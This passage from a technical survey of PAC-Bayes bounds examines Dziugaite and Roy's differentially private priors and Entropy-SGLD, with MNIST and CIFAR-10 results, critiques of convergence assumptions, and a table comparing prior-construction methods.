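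Dziugaite and Roy show that the prior does not have to be private itself if it is close to one that is. Let w* be an exact Gibbs draw, w the output of SGLD and r the distance between them. If both priors are Gaussians with standard deviation s for each weight, then

KL(ρ‖π_{w*}) ≤ KL(ρ‖π_w) + r²/(2s²) + (r/s²)·(average of ‖θ − w‖ under ρ)

The private bound holds for π_{w*}, so adding the last two terms gives a valid bound that uses the known prior π_w. If the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of w is W, one can pair their draws so that r exceeds W/√δ′ with probability at most δ′.

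The average in the last term can be large. For a Gibbs posterior, Dziugaite and Roy bound it by s[√(2βΔ) + √(2/π)], where π is the number 3.14159…, but this bound is correct only for a single weight. At β = 0 the posterior is the Gaussian prior, and with d weights the average distance from its centre is about s√d. The bound s[√d + √(2βΔ)] holds in any dimension.

With 126,711 weights, β = 245, Δ = 4 and s = 0.064, the correction stays below 100 nats only if r, the distance between the complete weight vectors, is at most about 0.016. That is only a quarter of the prior's standard deviation for a single weight. For δ′ = 0.05, W must be at most about 0.0036. No known convergence theorem guarantees a W this small for a real network at a practical step size.

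### Entropy-SGLD

Dziugaite and Roy applied private priors to Entropy-SGD, the algorithm that fits the centre w of a Gaussian prior by increasing the local entropy F(w). Their version, Entropy-SGLD, adds noise to each update of the centre:

w ← w + (η/2)·∇F(w) + √(η/κ)·ξ

Here κ is an inverse temperature for the outer loop. The update aims to sample w with density proportional to exp(κF(w)). Replacing one example changes F by at most βΔ/n, so an exact draw has

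ε = 2κβΔ/n

For MNIST they set κ = 1, β = √n ≈ 245 and Δ = 4, which gives ε ≈ 0.0327. With β = √n, the privacy penalty in nats does not depend on n, so its contribution to the bound falls as 1/n. They used an older form of the private bound, with a penalty of 128 nats instead of 44, but even this adds only about 0.002 to the right-hand side.

On two-class MNIST, a convolutional network had a test error of about 2% and a bound of about 3%, much tighter than the earlier 16.1% bound for an optimised Gaussian with a data-free prior. The measured generalisation gap was close to zero, and the network did not overfit random labels even after thousands of epochs. SGLD applied directly to the training loss at the same privacy level gave test errors about three percentage points higher. Two fully connected networks had nearly identical results and bounds, although one had almost three times as many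 weights as the other.

On ten-class MNIST, the bounds exceeded the test errors by about three percentage points. A fully connected network overfitted random labels by about two points after roughly 1,000 epochs, and longer training did not increase the overfitting. A convolutional network overfitted by less than one point.

CIFAR-10 needed a colder posterior, so Dziugaite and Roy lowered κ to 0.004 while keeping κβ at 2,000. This raised β to 500,000 at the same level of privacy. The best network had a training error of about 0.06, a test error of about 0.19 and an error bound of about 0.32.

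All these limits assume that SGLD has converged. Dziugaite and Roy ran it well beyond the point where the training error stopped changing, but they call the bounds optimistic because they could not measure how far it still was from convergence. The theory also ignores errors from the short inner loop that estimates ∇F. The outer update as printed lacks weight decay, and without it the update has no stationary distribution on unbounded weights.

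Dziugaite and Roy saw almost no violations of their bounds, but the CIFAR-10 result looks less reassuring under their newer theorem. At ε = 0.32, the older penalty is 0.205, most of the gap between 0.06 and 0.32, while the newer penalty is 0.053. If the reported errors all describe the same randomised predictor, the newer penalty lowers the limit from 0.32 to about 0.17, or at most 0.18 allowing for rounding. This is below the measured test error of 0.19, so the sampling was probably too inaccurate to support the guarantee.

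Dziugaite and Roy also report that the test error was 5–10 times worse than SGD's, and they suggest that differential privacy may be too strict a form of stability for this purpose. Entropy-SGD's best setting in the earlier experiments, β = 20,000, has too little noise for a tight private bound.

### Data, penalties and assumptions compared

All four methods assume independent examples and a bounded loss. The last column lists what each assumes beyond this.

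| Method | Data for the prior | Data for the bound | Added penalty | Unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split prior | m examples | The other n − m | Division by n − m instead of n | None |
| Recursive priors | Chunks 1 to t − 1 at step t | Chunks t to T at step t; all chunks at step 1 | An excess-loss bound at each later step, with T inside the logarithm | None |
| Private prior, exact Gibbs draw | All n | All n | ε²/2 + ε√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) | None, but exact draws are intractable for networks |
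| Private prior from SGLD or Entropy-SGLD | All n | All n | The same, plus a term for the distance from an exact draw | The sampler is close to its target, and the estimated divergence is accurate |
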